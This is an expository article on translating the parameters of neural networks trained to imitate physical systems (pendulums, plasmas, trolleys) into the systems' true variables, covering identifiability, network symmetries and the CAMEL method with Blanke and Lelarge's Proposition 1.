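# Recovering the true variables of a system from the parameters of a neural network trained to imitate it

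## What is translated into what

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. If the examples are recordings of a pendulum, an artery or a cloud of charged particles, the trained network imitates that system by giving nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. The numbers aren't labeled with physical quantities, but in some form they have to reflect whatever distinguishes this pendulum from a heavier one. Several research groups have therefore fitted a second model, the translator, which takes numbers from inside a trained network and estimates masses, charges or rates. These quantities determine how the system behaves and are called its true variables, written φ.

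### A pendulum with a motor

Blanke and Lelarge (2023), in *Interpretable Meta-Learning of Physical Systems*, start from a pendulum that a motor drives at the pivot. Its motion obeys

$$I\ddot{q} + m g \sin q = u$$

where $q$ is the angle, $\ddot{q}$ the angular acceleration, $g$ the strength of gravity and $u$ the torque from the motor. The moment of inertia $I$ measures how hard the pendulum is to set turning, and $m$ is its mass. (No length appears because the equation takes the distance from the pivot to the mass as one unit.)

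An experimenter who has recorded the motion and the torque but does not know the equation can still train a network to return the torque $u$ for any angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration. The network is never given the inertia $I$ or the mass $m$. But two pendulums with different $I$ and $m$ need different torques for the same motion, so anything that predicts the torque well for both must hold something equivalent to those two values. The translator is meant to recover them from the network's parameters.

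A small network for this purpose might have three inputs, two layers of 16 units each, and a single output unit. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. Every unit except the output then passes the sum through a fixed curve, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. *Neural Network Approach to Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena* (2022) gives the number of parameters in a layer of $n$ units that receives $k$ numbers as $n(k+1)$, so this network has 64 + 272 + 17 = 353 parameters.

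Training starts from random parameter values. A program compares the network's torques with the recorded ones, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this, often many thousands of times, until the error stops falling. This method, called gradient descent, is needed because no formula gives the best values directly. A second run from a different random start usually ends with 353 different numbers but almost the same predictions, partly because of symmetries such as reordering the hidden units, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The mass therefore can't be read from a fixed position in the list of parameters.

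After training, the parameters stay put. The values that the units compute along the way, the activations, change with every new input.

### Fitting a translator and scoring it

Say that training has produced, for each of several pendulums, two learned numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$, and that the experimenter has put each pendulum on a scale. The simplest translator estimates the mass as a weighted sum:

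$$\hat{m} = p_0 + p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2$$

Least-squares regression picks the coefficients $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between estimated and true masses. Unlike training the network, this has an exact solution that a computer finds in one step.

Two scores are common. The mean squared error is the average of those squared differences, in squared units of the variable. R² compares the squared differences with the ones that would result from guessing the average mass $\bar{m}$ every time:

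$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (m_j - \hat{m}_j)^2}{\sum_j (m_j - \bar{m})^2}$$

If four pendulums have masses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg and the estimates are 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8 kg, the squared errors add up to 0.10 and the mean squared error is 0.025. Guessing the mean, 2.5 kg, for every pendulum would give squared errors that add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 0.10/5 = 0.98. An R² of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean.

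R² depends on how much the systems differ from one another. If the four pendulums had weighed 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6 kg, errors of the same size would have given an R² of −4. Both scores are much more informative on systems that were not used to fit the translator, because a translator with enough coefficients can match any data it is fitted to.

### The procedure from start to finish

In outline, the work goes like this:

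1. Collect recordings from systems whose true variables are known.
2. Train the network or networks to imitate the recordings, without supplying the true variables.
3. Extract the learned parameters that differ from one system to the next.
4. Fit the translator on pairs of extracted parameters and known true variables, and score it on systems held back for the purpose.
5. For a new system, obtain its learned parameters from its own recordings and feed them to the translator.

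Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, went through all five with turbulent plasma, the hot ionised gas in fusion machines. They simulated 400 plasmas, each with its own values of two variables: $g$, which controls how strongly density and swirling motion affect each other, and κ, which sets the imposed density gradient. On 320 of these, they trained a network that computes 128 functions of the plasma's state, common to all the simulations, together with matrices specific to each one. For a new plasma, they kept the functions fixed and computed only a new matrix, with a formula. Their translator took as input eigenvalues derived from the matrices, which describe how fast patterns in the plasma fade or oscillate, rather than the matrices themselves. It used kernel ridge regression, a relative of least squares that can fit curves.

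On the 80 held-out plasmas, R² was 0.932 for $g$ and 0.992 for κ. If those 80 were spread evenly over the simulated ranges, the typical error was about 0.04 for $g$, which ran from 0 to 0.5, and about 0.06 for κ, which ran from 1 to 3.5. Both estimates are good, though the one for $g$ is not highly precise.

### Three ways to arrange the networks

The plasma study used one shared network plus a small part specific to each system. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) states the general idea that the shared parameters should hold as much as possible of what all the systems have in common, while each system's own set of system-specific parameters, written $w$, should hold only what is peculiar to that system.

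For the pendulum, the shared part could compute two functions of the motion, with $w$ setting how much of each to add. Ideally, the functions would be $\ddot{q}$ and $g \sin q$, and $w$ would equal $(I, m)$. But training could just as well produce the sum and the difference of those two functions. The same torque then requires $w_1 = (I+m)/2$ and $w_2 = (I-m)/2$, neither of which is a mass or an inertia. Fitting a translator on a few labelled pendulums would give $I = w_1 + w_2$ and $m = w_1 - w_2$.

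The system-specific part can be very small. *Learning Interpretable Hierarchical Dynamical Systems Models from Time Series Data* (Brenner, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives each system a short learned vector, which shared matrices expand into a full set of network weights. Of the 6,912 parameters trained for 64 versions of the Lorenz-63 model, a three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere, 6,336 were shared, leaving nine per system.

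A second arrangement trains a separate network for each system, with nothing shared between them. In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) trained one small network per sine wave, each from its own random start, and then trained another network to predict a wave's frequency from the weights and biases of the network that reproduced it. A small network that reproduces a single signal is called an implicit neural representation, or INR. The wider field is weight-space learning, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as treating trained weights as a kind of data. *The Reference Matters* (2026) states the goal in almost the same terms as the translator's: given a collection of trained models, each with a known attribute, predict the attribute from the parameters.

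This makes translation much harder. The translator's input is now all 353 parameters of a pendulum network instead of two, and with fewer than 353 labelled pendulums, a linear translator could generally match any list of masses exactly, even random numbers. The different random starts add to the difficulty because the parameter at a given position has no fixed role across networks. However, this arrangement suits existing networks that were not trained with translation in mind.

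The third arrangement works within a single system. Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, simulated 960 particles that attract one another according to their masses. One network computes the pull between any two neighbours, and each particle has two numbers of its own. Training adjusts the network and these numbers together until the predicted accelerations are accurate. The masses the team derived from the trained model matched the true ones with an R² of 1.00. When a translator derives such values from a trained model, its labelled examples are individual particles, or individual neurons in a brain recording, and one system can supply hundreds of them.

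### Two neighbouring tasks

Some papers examine a network's activations instead of its parameters. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), a network called SciNet receives a recording of a damped pendulum and compresses it into three units before predicting the pendulum's later positions. The activation of one unit followed the damping factor and that of another the spring constant, while the third unit was not needed. SciNet's parameters are identical for every pendulum, so the values for a particular pendulum appear only in the activations, which depend on the recording. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) likewise looks for intermediate quantities in a network's computation, to find out which numerical method transformers use to predict an oscillating spring.

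The other related method estimates the variables directly from the data, and it is plainly the better choice for the pendulum above. Each recorded instant gives one linear equation in the two unknowns $I$ and $m$, and least squares estimates both from these equations without a network. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) includes a direct fit of this kind for a pendulum at small angles. Allier and colleagues remark that when the governing equations are known, it is generally possible to recover the properties of objects even from noisy or incomplete data.

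Using a network to recover the variables makes sense when the system's equation is missing or wrong. Blanke and Lelarge added friction to two simulated machines, which made the textbook equation inaccurate. They also worked with Upkie, a simulated wheeled robot for which they had no equation.

One can also skip the equation and train a network to output the variables directly. *Deep learning parameter estimation and quantum control of single molecule* (2026) does this with a network that maps 55 measured values to physical parameters. This approach requires the true variables for every training system. A translator needs them only at the last step, so the imitating network can also learn from unlabelled systems.

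### What it is for, and what it cannot do alone

Scientists want the translation because the purpose of an experiment is often to learn the variable rather than to make predictions. In medicine and neuroscience, recordings from one patient tend to be short, so Brenner and colleagues pool data from many people in one model and keep a few numbers for each person, which can then be used to compare them. In control, the translation is useful for speed. When a robot picks up a load, its mass changes, and a controller that can calculate the new mass from its own updated parameters can adjust while the robot is moving. Blanke and Lelarge tested this by quadrupling the mass of Upkie's torso partway through a run. Interpretability is another reason, since a network whose parameters convert into kilograms is easier to check than one that only predicts well.

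Fitting a translator requires labelled systems, whose true variables have been measured. A translator's output can be read as mass because somebody weighed the pendulums it was fitted on. Suppose the pendulums also differ in bearing friction, which nobody has measured. One of the system-specific parameters may well follow the friction closely, but without friction values to fit a translator to, the experimenter sees only that the parameter varies from pendulum to pendulum.

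*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training without labels can separate a system's variables, but only up to their order and a smooth rescaling of each. The experimenter would have one number for inertia and one for mass without knowing which was which, or in what units. In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) replace labels with groups of recordings known to come from the same environment, which are easier to obtain. This helps to recover the hidden variable but does not identify which physical quantity it represents.

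Large language models are not a reliable way round this, because they sometimes supply the wrong names. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of four game-playing networks, and over three runs each model named the right game 12 times out of 12. On three new games that the team had designed, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked, and it often named a familiar game instead. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures, after shuffling the order of its outputs. The model still found which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret,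 because it took the names from the standard order.

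## Deciding which true variables can be recovered

A translator can fail because the recordings contain no information about the variable. No network trained on them can then hold it, and a different experiment is needed. A translator can also fail when the network does hold the variable, because very different sets of parameters can produce the same outputs and the translator recovers the wrong value from them. Fixing this requires a different translator or a different way of training. Because the remedies differ, it is useful to know which problem applies before training anything.

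### When the recordings do not fix the variable

Take the motor off the pendulum. With no torque, its equation becomes

$$\ddot{q} = -\frac{m}{I}\, g \sin q$$

and mass and inertia enter only through the ratio $m/I$. A pendulum with $I = 1$ and $m = 2$ swings exactly like one with $I = 2$ and $m = 4$ if both start at the same angle and speed. No recording of free swings can separate them, however long or precise it is.

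Applying a known torque distinguishes the two pendulums. If both hang at rest, where gravity has no turning effect, a torque of 3 accelerates the first at 3 and the second at 1.5. This determines $I$, and the free swing then determines $m$. But the experimenter has to know the torque in absolute units. If the motor's calibration is wrong by an unknown factor, the estimates of $I$ and $m$ are both wrong by that factor, and only their ratio is certain.

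The type of motion matters too. Suppose the motor drives a small, steady oscillation at a single frequency ω. For small angles $\sin q$ is nearly $q$, and in a steady oscillation $\ddot{q} = -\omega^2 q$, so

$$u = (mg - I\omega^2)\, q$$

and the recording fixes just one number, $mg - I\omega^2$. With $g$ rounded to 10 and ω = 2, the pendulum with $I = 1$ and $m = 2$ gives 16, and so does one with $I = 2$ and $m = 2.4$. At ω = 3 they give 11 and 6, so driving the pendulum at a second frequency is enough to tell them apart.

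These ambiguities are exact. With sine waves, $A\sin(\omega x)$, the problem is more often one of degree. Compare $2\sin(0.05x)$ with $1\sin(0.1x)$ on the interval from −π to π. Because $\sin(0.1x) = 2\sin(0.05x)\cos(0.05x)$, the difference between them is

$$2\sin(0.05x)\,[1 - \cos(0.05x)]$$

which is largest at the ends of the interval. There the waves reach 0.3129 and 0.3090, a difference of about 0.004. The series for the sine explains why they are so close:

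$$A\sin(\omega x) = A\omega\, x - \frac{A\omega^3}{6}x^3 + \dots$$

For a slow wave the first term dominates, and it contains only the product of amplitude and frequency, which is 0.1 for both waves. Only the much smaller cubic term separates $A$ from ω. If the noise in each sample has a standard deviation of 0.05, roughly 29,000 evenly spaced samples are needed for the difference between the two cubic terms to reach twice its standard error. If the standard deviation is 0.01, about 1,200 are needed. So with modest noise and a few hundred samples, only the product can be recovered.

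Amplitude and frequency are easy to recover from faster waves. $2\sin(x)$ and $1\sin(2x)$ also have the same product of amplitude and frequency, but at x = π/2 one equals 2 and the other 0. A wider interval also helps, since the two slow waves differ by 2 at x = 10π. So whether a variable is identifiable depends on the equation, the recording window and where a system falls in the range. A translator tested on a mixture of slow and fast waves could have a good R² overall even if its amplitude estimates for the slow ones are nearly useless.

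A translator can even achieve a high R² for a variable that the recordings don't determine. If every pendulum in the laboratory has $I = 1$, the ratio $m/I$ equals the mass, and a translator fitted on free swings will appear to recover the mass. For a pendulum with $I = 2$, it will return half the true mass.

Quantities the experimenter supplies also limit what counts as recovered. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three simulated systems, one of them a layer of shallow water. The learned force, as a function of water height, matched the true one with a slope of 1.000, but only up to an added constant, because adding a constant leaves every trajectory unchanged. They had also given the model the strength of gravity, so they call the fitted coefficient "effective" and do not claim to have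 discovered gravity from the data.

### One function, many parameter settings

Now suppose the recordings do fix the variables. A trolley on a track rolls freely between −1 and 1. Beyond 1 it compresses a spring of stiffness $k$, and beyond −1 on the other side a spring of stiffness $c$. The size of the push it feels at position $x$ is

$$f(x) = k\max(0,\, x-1) + c\max(0,\, -x-1)$$

A network with one input and two hidden units can compute this exactly using ReLU, a curve that replaces negative values with zero. The other common curve is tanh, which is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. For $k = 5$ and $c = 2$, the first row below gives one setting of the parameters, and the other rows give changes that leave the output the same for every input.

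| Change | Unit 1 (incoming, bias, outgoing) | Unit 2 (incoming, bias, outgoing) | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1, 5 | −1, −1, 2 | |
| Swap the units | −1, −1, 2 | 1, −1, 5 | Any curve |
| Scale unit 1 by 10 | 10, −10, 0.5 | −1, −1, 2 | ReLU |
| Flip the signs of unit 1 | −1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 2 | tanh |

Swapping (permutation) works because the output is a sum, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Scaling works because max(0, 10z) = 10·max(0, z), so dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change. The same is true for any positive factor. Sign flips work because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Other architectures add more symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many of them. In a transformer's attention layer, for example, you can multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix as long as you multiply its partner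 by the inverse.

The pendulum network with two layers of 16 units has (16!)², or about 4 × 10²⁶, orderings of its hidden units. With tanh, each ordering has about 4 billion possible sign patterns. With ReLU, each of the 32 units instead has a scale factor that can take any positive value.

Suppose we fit a linear translator only to networks like the one in the first row, with the right-hand spring in unit 1 and incoming weights of 1 and −1. Regression then finds that $k$ equals the outgoing weight of unit 1, with an R² of 1. But instead of 5, the translator returns 2 for the swapped network and 0.5 for the scaled one, even though the trolley and the network's outputs are the same in all three cases.

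Fitting the translator on networks with their units in mixed order doesn't solve the problem. If a random half of the networks have their units swapped, the two outgoing weights are equally informative about $k$, so regression gives each a coefficient of one half, and the translator returns the average stiffness of the two springs. When $k$ and $c$ vary independently over the same range, its R² for $k$ is 0.5, and adding more networks doesn't raise it.

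Yet the function does determine $k$, since the push at x = 2 equals $k$ in every ReLU version of the network. The failure comes from the translator and can be avoided. One way is to multiply the weights along each path from input to output, which removes the effect of scaling. The path through unit 1 gives 1 × 5 = 5 in one row and 10 × 0.5 = 5 in the other. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) describes whole networks by these products and similar ones that start from a bias. Swapping units still reorders the products, so a translator that uses them also needs a design that ignores order. Alternatively, the translator can send the network a probe input such as x = 2 and use the response.

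### How far a function determines its network

For tanh networks, permutation and sign flips are nearly the only ways to change the parameters without changing the function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer have the same function, their parameters are the same up to permutation and sign flips. Fefferman and Markel extended this to deeper networks in 1993. Both results exclude networks with redundant units. If a unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can be anything, and two units with identical incoming weights and biases can split a total outgoing weight of 5 as 2 + 3 or as 4 + 1. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) describes the conditions for deep tanh networks as few and generic, meaning that almost all parameter settings meet them.

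The function a ReLU network computes consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where one unit switches on or off. Creases from the first hidden layer are straight, but a crease from the second layer bends where it crosses one from the first, because the second-layer unit's input changes slope there. The bends therefore show which unit comes earlier and how strongly the two are connected. In 2020 Rolnick and Kording turned this into a procedure for reconstructing a network from its function. It requires each unit's crease to cross those of all units in the neighbouring layers, and the relevant creases to be visible in the output.

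Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has parameter settings that the function determines in this way. These settings come in open sets, so a small enough change to one gives another. The proof also shows that the number of independent ways the parameters can change the function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which is 353 − 32 = 321 for the pendulum network. It is still unknown whether such settings exist when a hidden layer has only one unit.

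That is a result about existence, and the same paper constructs other open sets where the function does not fix the parameters, even though no unit is superfluous. The trolley provides a small example of a further problem. If both springs have a stiffness of 5, then

$$5\max(0,x-1) + 5\max(0,-x-1) = 5\max(0,1-x) + 5\max(0,x+1) - 10$$

Both sides equal 0 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 2. Both units now face the other way, which scaling by a positive factor can't achieve, and an output bias of −10 keeps the two sides equal. When the stiffnesses differ, a sloping line is left over and the two sides no longer match. Grillo and Montúfar trace this kind of ambiguity to a cancellation between units, which doesn't occur at almost all parameter settings. For networks with one hidden layer, the survey by Zhao and colleagues omits this ambiguity and mentions only the exception in which two units switch at the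 same boundary.

Hidden symmetries are parameter changes, other than permutation and scaling, that leave the network's function unchanged. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four sources. First, a unit may never switch on, so its outgoing weight has no effect. For example, a second-layer unit with incoming weights of −1 and −2 and a bias of −1 receives only zeros and positive numbers, so its total is always negative. Second, two units in consecutive layers may never be active for the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. Third, a later layer may remove detail that earlier layers produced. Fourth, the outputs of a layer may all lie in a plane, so the weights of a unit in the next layer can change in ways that leave its total the same everywhere on that plane.

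Hidden symmetries seem to be common, at least before training. Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures and counted the independent ways in which the parameters could change the function. Reaching the maximum count suggests that a network has no hidden symmetries. With three hidden layers, 25% of networks reached it with 5 inputs and 5 units per layer, 48% with 10 of each, and 66% with 15 of each. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the method can undercount but not overcount, and training could raise or lower them.

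This is compatible with a theorem by Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. They proved that scaling and permutation are the only symmetries of ReLU networks among quasianalytic maps, which are smooth maps whose behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. The theorem covers only maps that preserve the function at every parameter setting, whereas a hidden symmetry needs to preserve it only in part of the parameter space.

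Two networks trained on the same pendulum won't compute exactly the same function, and they will match closely only where there were recordings. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues address the limited range by giving a condition under which exact agreement on part of the input space determines a ReLU network's parameters up to permutation and scaling. Approximate agreement is harder to handle. They cite a result that, with three or more units in the first hidden layer, a sequence of functions can shrink towards zero while the parameters of every network that computes them grow without limit. So two networks can imitate a pendulum almost equally well and still have very different parameters, even after allowing for permutation and scaling.

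### The working rule

A translator only has to recover one or two properties of the system, not all 353 parameters, and the requirement for those properties is simpler.

A network with parameters θ computes a function $f_\theta$, and the translator estimates the true variables φ as $T(\theta)$. Suppose that $T$ must be right for every θ that imitates a system. If two systems have the same function but different true variables, any θ that imitates one also imitates the other, and the single estimate $T(\theta)$ can't be right for both. The true variables must therefore depend only on the system's function $f$, so that φ = $h(f)$ for some rule $h$. Conversely, if such a rule exists, so does a translator, which computes $f_\theta$ from θ and applies $h$ to it. For the trolley, $h$ evaluates the function at x = 2.

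As a working rule, a translator can work for every equivalent parameter setting only if the learned function determines the variables being recovered. Hidden symmetries don't rule out translation, because they don't change the function. They do make $h$ harder to find by regression on raw weights, and a few hundred labelled networks may not be enough.

The rule needs care where recordings are missing. If the trolley never went past x = 1, the number its network returns at x = 2 has nothing to do with the right-hand spring. Wang and colleagues make the same point about physical parameters. No amount of data from inside the training range determines the response outside it unless the modeller restricts how a parameter enters the equations.

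When all systems share one network, the rule applies to the system-specific parameters $w$, with the shared parameters held fixed. Swapping two shared units then affects every system in the same way. If the true variables enter the equation linearly and the training error is zero, the remaining ambiguity is linear and least squares can resolve it. *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2024) restates this result from Blanke and Lelarge.

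### The exception: traces of training

A laboratory's networks come from one training procedure, so they are only a small sample of all the parameter settings that compute the same function. A translator may therefore succeed on them by using information in the parameters that the function doesn't contain.

In the mild version, all the trolley networks start from the same random values. Starting values normally determine which unit takes on which feature (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026), so the right-hand spring may well end up in the same unit each time, and a linear translator on the raw weights can work. It will probably fail on a network trained from a different start. Fixing some of the weights in advance, so that the units are no longer interchangeable, doesn't always work. *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, the same 2026 paper, shows that when a layer's inputs vary in only a few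 independent directions, its units can often still take over one another's roles.

In the more misleading version, the function doesn't determine the variable at all. When a ReLU network is trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of each unit's squared incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights, stays constant. Deng and colleagues describe this conservation law, which earlier work had established. For unit 1 of the trolley network, this number is 1 + 1 − 25 = −23. Scaling the unit by 10 changes it to 199.75 without changing the function. If someone trained the networks for heavy pendulums from larger starting weights than those for light ones, the number would differ between the two groups. A translator could then estimate mass from the parameters of networks trained on free swings, even though the function contains only $m/I$.

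Neither paper fits a translator to such traces, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. The resulting estimates would be fragile, because the trace changes with the starting scale. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also erases the trace by pushing the incoming and outgoing sums towards balance.

### A checklist before training

1. Write down exactly what the network will receive and return, including any rescaling. Dividing each pendulum's torques by their own standard deviation looks harmless, but it leaves only $m/I$ recoverable unless the translator also gets the divisor.
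2. If the equation is known, look for changes to the true variables that leave the recordings the same, such as doubling both $I$ and $m$ in a free swing.
3. Simulate small changes as well, and compare their effect with the noise. Raising the amplitude of $\sin(0.1x)$ by 1% and lowering its frequency by 1% alters the wave by only about 0.0001 on the interval from −π to π. Repeat this across the whole range of systems, since fast waves behave differently.
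4. Hold one variable at a wrong value and refit the others to the simulated data. If the fit is just as good, the data don't fix that variable. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on a trained model: they held its rate of energy loss at wrong values and retrained the rest, and the fit was still best at the true rate.
5. Without an equation, compare labelled systems in pairs. If two pendulums of different mass give recordings that agree to within the noise under the same conditions, mass is not recoverable from those recordings.
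6. Check whether the true variables are correlated among the labelled systems. If they are, add systems that break the pattern.
7. Check that any simulator conserves what it should, such as energy, over the full length of the planned experiments. Wang and colleagues found two integration errors and a spurious force this way, all of which would later have looked like faults in the learned model.
8. For each variable that fails, either change the experiment or translate a combination that the data do fix, such as $m/I$ or $A\omega$.
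9. List the symmetries of the chosen network and decide how the translator will cope with them. Plan to train several networks per system from different random starts, with the same range of starting weights for every system, so that a translator that depends on the start gives itself away.

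## Training one network on many systems and fitting a linear translator

Separate networks for every pendulum bring in all the symmetries of the last section. Blanke and Lelarge avoid most of them by training a single network on all the systems and giving each system only a short vector of its own. Their method, Context-Affine Multi-Environment Learning (CAMEL), makes this prediction for an input $x$:

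$$F(x; w) = c(x) + w \cdot v(x)$$

For the pendulum, $x$ describes the motion at one instant. The network computes a number $c(x)$ and a list of $r$ features $v(x)$, using the same parameters for every system. Each system has its own vector $w$ of $r$ numbers, which set how much of each feature to add.

The form follows a common pattern in physics, where the quantities that vary between experiments are often coefficients in the equation, as inertia and mass are for the pendulum. For example, the electric potential around fixed point charges is a sum of terms, each proportional to one charge. For any robot made of rigid parts, the motor forces are linear in the masses and moments of inertia.

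### Training and adapting

The training program stores a vector $w_t$ for each of the $T$ training systems and treats its entries as ordinary parameters. Gradient descent then lowers the total squared error

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c(x_t^{(i)}) + w_t \cdot v(x_t^{(i)}) - y_t^{(i)}\right)^2$$

where $y_t^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th recorded output of system $t$. At each step, the errors on all systems move the shared parameters, while $w_t$ responds only to the errors on system $t$. The true variables appear nowhere in this sum.

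To fit a new system, the experimenter freezes the shared parameters. Each recording then gives one linear equation, $y - c(x) = w \cdot v(x)$, in the $r$ unknown entries of $w$, and the experimenter solves for them with the least-squares formula. The solution is unique only if the recordings include $r$ whose vectors $v(x)$ are linearly independent. Repeated recordings of a pendulum at rest, for example, count only once because they all give the same equation.

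On a moving robot, $w$ can also change after every measurement. If $u$ is the latest control value and $v$ the latest features, the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w + (u - w \cdot v)\, M v$$

where $M$ is a small $r \times r$ matrix that the program updates as well. The correction is proportional to the latest prediction error, and with $r = 4$ it takes only a few dozen multiplications.

### What training leaves open

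Take any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $A$, replace every $w$ by $A^\top w$ and replace $v(x)$ by $A^{-1}v(x)$. The predictions stay the same, because

$$(A^\top w) \cdot (A^{-1} v) = w^\top A A^{-1} v = w \cdot v$$

The two versions therefore have the same training error. For example, the pendulum network learned half the sum and half the difference of inertia and mass. Adding a fixed vector $b$ to every $w$ and subtracting $b \cdot v(x)$ from $c(x)$ also leaves the network's output unchanged. The axes, units and zero point of $w$ are therefore arbitrary, but they are the same for every system, so a few labelled systems can determine them.

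Proposition 1 of Blanke and Lelarge rules out any further ambiguity. Suppose that a system's output is $\varphi \cdot \nu(x)$, where φ holds its $n$ true variables and ν is a list of $n$ unknown functions. (This is the version without $c$.) The conditions are:

1. The recordings of all $T$ training systems use the same $N$ inputs.
2. The length $r$ of $w$ is at least $n$, and smaller than both $N$ and $T$.
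3. The vectors $\nu(x)$ at those inputs span all $n$ dimensions.
4. The true variables of the training systems also span all $n$ dimensions.
5. The training error is zero.

Then one matrix $P$, with $n$ rows and $r$ columns, satisfies $\varphi_t = P w_t$ for every training system. A second matrix $Q$ turns the learned features into the true functions at the $N$ inputs, and $QP^\top$ is the identity.

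The proof is short. Write all the outputs in a table with one row per input and one column per system. With true quantities the table equals $G\Phi^\top$, where the rows of $G$ are the vectors $\nu(x)$ and the rows of $\Phi$ are the true variables. With learned quantities it equals $VW^\top$, where the rows of $V$ are the features and the rows of $W$ are the learned vectors. Zero training error makes the two equal:

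$$G\Phi^\top = VW^\top$$

By condition 3, $G$ has a left inverse $G^+$, so $G^+G$ is the identity. Multiplying both sides by $G^+$ gives $\Phi^\top = (G^+V)W^\top$, so $P = G^+V$. Condition 4 gives $Q$ in the same way. If the equation also has a term that doesn't depend on φ, the argument still works if we add an entry of 1 to each φ and $w$, and the translator gains an intercept. The same $P$ works for a new system if its $w$ reproduces the system's outputs at those $N$ inputs.

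Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) proved in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* that when several regression tasks share one network and each has its own linear output layer, the data determine the features up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, provided there are at least as many linearly independent tasks as features. With further assumptions about which hidden factors cause the output in each task, they reduce the ambiguity to order and scale, though an experimenter with labels doesn't need those assumptions.

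### What fails without each condition

Suppose the experimenter breaks condition 1 by swinging the light pendulums only through small angles and the heavy ones only through large angles. The network can then use one pair of features at small angles and a differently mixed pair at large angles, with the heavy pendulums' vectors mixed to match. The training error is still zero, but light and heavy pendulums need different matrices. Mixing the features differently is much harder when the recordings overlap, so the inputs probably don't have to be exactly equal in practice, and they aren't in any of the robot experiments below.

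Condition 4 fails if every training pendulum has $m = 2I$. A single feature, $\ddot q + 2g\sin q$, then fits them all, so the network can't imitate a pendulum with a different ratio of $m$ to $I$, and the translator can't recover that pendulum's $m$ and $I$. Condition 3 fails for the small oscillation at one frequency described earlier, because the two functions of the motion are proportional.

The upper limits on $r$ rule out trivial fits, and the algebra above doesn't use them. With four systems and vectors of length four, the network can make each feature a copy of one system and set the vectors to (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. This fits any four systems perfectly, even ones whose variables act non-linearly. A translator with four coefficients per variable then fits any four labels perfectly too, so neither fit is evidence that the network has recovered the true variables.

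Real training never reaches zero error, and Proposition 1 doesn't bound how wrong the translation can be when the training error is small but not zero. Variables with a weak effect on the output are most at risk of being mistranslated, because leaving them out of the network raises the training error only slightly.

### Choosing the length of w

Blanke and Lelarge advise a length $r$ above the estimated number of varying quantities and below the number of training systems. They didn't follow this strictly, since $r$ equalled the number of varying quantities in one experiment (three charges) and the number of training systems in another (four, for a cartpole with two varying masses). *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), which trains control policies for a simulated pendulum, uses the number of varying quantities plus one and describes this as common practice.

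If the number of varying quantities is unknown, one can train with vectors that are probably longer than necessary and count the directions in which the learned vectors differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning Generalizable Dynamics from Trajectories*, did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in order. For an oscillator with three varying quantities, they tried vectors of length 3, 4 and 5, and three directions always accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Low, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Function Spaces Without Kernels*, used the same idea in two training procedures. One adds features one at a time until they explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 99%, and the other trains more features than necessary and then removes the extra ones.

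Both counts depend on the arbitrary scale of $w$. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ have equal variance, training could produce $w = (\varphi_1,\ 0.01\,\varphi_2)$, with a second feature 100 times larger to compensate. The first direction would then hold 99.99% of the variance, and a 99% threshold would discard $\varphi_2$. Running the same analysis on the predicted outputs of all systems at a common set of inputs is safer, because rescaling $w$ in this way doesn't change those outputs.

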